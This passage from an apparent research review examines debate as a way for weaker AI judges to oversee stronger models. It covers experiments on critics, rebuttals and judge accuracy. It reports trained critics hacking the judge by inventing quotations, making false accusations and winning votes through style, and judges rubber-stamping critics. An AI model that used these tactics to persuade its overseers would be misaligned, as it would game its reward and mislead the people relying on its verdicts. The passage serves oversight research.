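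Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of their problems and recognise correct solutions, and they had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving the problems and criticising solutions. A critic with little room to get better at finding real mistakes may have to win more often mainly by becoming more persuasive.

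This is plausible but untested. The two experiments also used different models, training methods and rules. On the harder problems, Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited the judge until they limited the length of its output. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train critics on easy and hard problems under the same length limit.

### What happens when the judge is weaker

The case for debate depends on whether it helps judges who cannot do the task themselves. To test this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was much easier to exploit, even with a critic. Letting the generator answer the critique made up for much of the loss and brought accuracy close to the normal judge's with a critic alone. This extra turn had not helped the normal judge.

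With the weaker judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. The judge then returned to discussing mathematical details, so the reply seems to have helped, but it did not make the debaters more restrained.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly, although the same kind of model learned to classify solutions well when it could give the verdict itself. An opponent may therefore recognise a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge is hard to persuade or its votes are too noisy to learn from. This result supports the opposition premise more directly than the critic's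 use of capitals does, because here the obstacle was the judge's response to a true claim.

The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can greatly reduce judge hacking by the side whose answer matters. Presentation still had an effect, though, since the researchers had to limit how much the critic wrote and its style still won votes. Mathematics also suits debate, because a judge can often check an objection by redoing a calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones.

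### Whether the critic needs training

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. Without training any model, the researchers could then calculate how accurate the solver would be if it submitted the most convincing of several solutions and the critic did the same with its critiques.

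On programming problems, picking the solution that most convinced the judge lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but picking the critic's most effective critique made almost no further difference. A critic also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs, although adding a reply to the critique lowered accuracy there. On logic puzzles, picking the most convincing solution raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Picking the most effective critique made almost no difference in either subject. The main analysis used only 28 questions, and the researchers could not rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

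This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early finding that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that a solver choosing from 20 drafts can submit only what it has already written, while a solver that trains for long enough may learn what a fixed critic always misses. If so, an untrained critic would be enough to improve individual verdicts, but training would require a critic that keeps learning.

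### Testimony and claims to verify

A critic cannot help if the judge makes poor use of the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also argued alone before the judge, a setup called open consultancy.

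The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done some checking themselves.

| Stronger and weaker model | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
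| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped significantly in the first three pairs, though the gain in the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs the false positive rate dropped by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

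The same distinction appears in research on human advice. Someone who sees a stranger's estimate of when the Suez Canal opened can treat it only as testimony. Its value depends on who gave it, so it is sensible to consider how sure the adviser sounds. A path drawn through a maze is a claim to verify, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. Objections can be of either kind. If a critic writes that a program fails when a list is empty, the judge can check that case, but if it writes only that the program has a fatal flaw, the judge has to take the critic's word for it. The confidence heuristic applies to testimony. For a claim the judge can verify, expressed confidence matters mainly because it affects whether the judge checks.

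A judge can write out its own working and still be led by the critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so it would have done about as well by copying the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update from June, says that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop.

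A judge that closely follows an honest critic would probably follow a dishonest one too, which would be dangerous if the critic were trained to win. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer and earned nothing for persuading the judge. One reader objected that this set-up was closer to an improved grading system than to a debate. Kenton and colleagues' critic stopped conceding when it was rewarded for winning.

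### Whether a critic cancels extra advocacy

The June update also added competition mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The mathematics results come closest to measuring whether an opponent cancels the effect of one-sided argument, because some judges saw only the proposed solution.

| Stronger and weaker model | Solution only | Proposer also argues | Proposer and critic argue |
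|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In all three pairs, the judge did worse when the proposer kept arguing for its solution. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the extra argument led judges to agree with wrong solutions. With a critic present, the first pair's judge did better than with the solution alone, the second recovered almost all of the loss, and the third recovered less than half. How well a critic offsets the proposer's persuasion therefore seems to depend on the judge and the critic, and it worked least well for the weakest pair. For the second pair, debate beat consultancy because the critic undid harm from the proposer's extra argument, which a developer could have avoided by showing the judge only the solution.

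The extra argument made little difference on the programming problems, so it is not always harmful. Rebuttals also added little. In the pairs that debate helped in the original experiments, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first response. For a single verdict, one independent critique may be enough. These experiments cannot show whether it would still be enough after the proposer and the critic had both trained to win.
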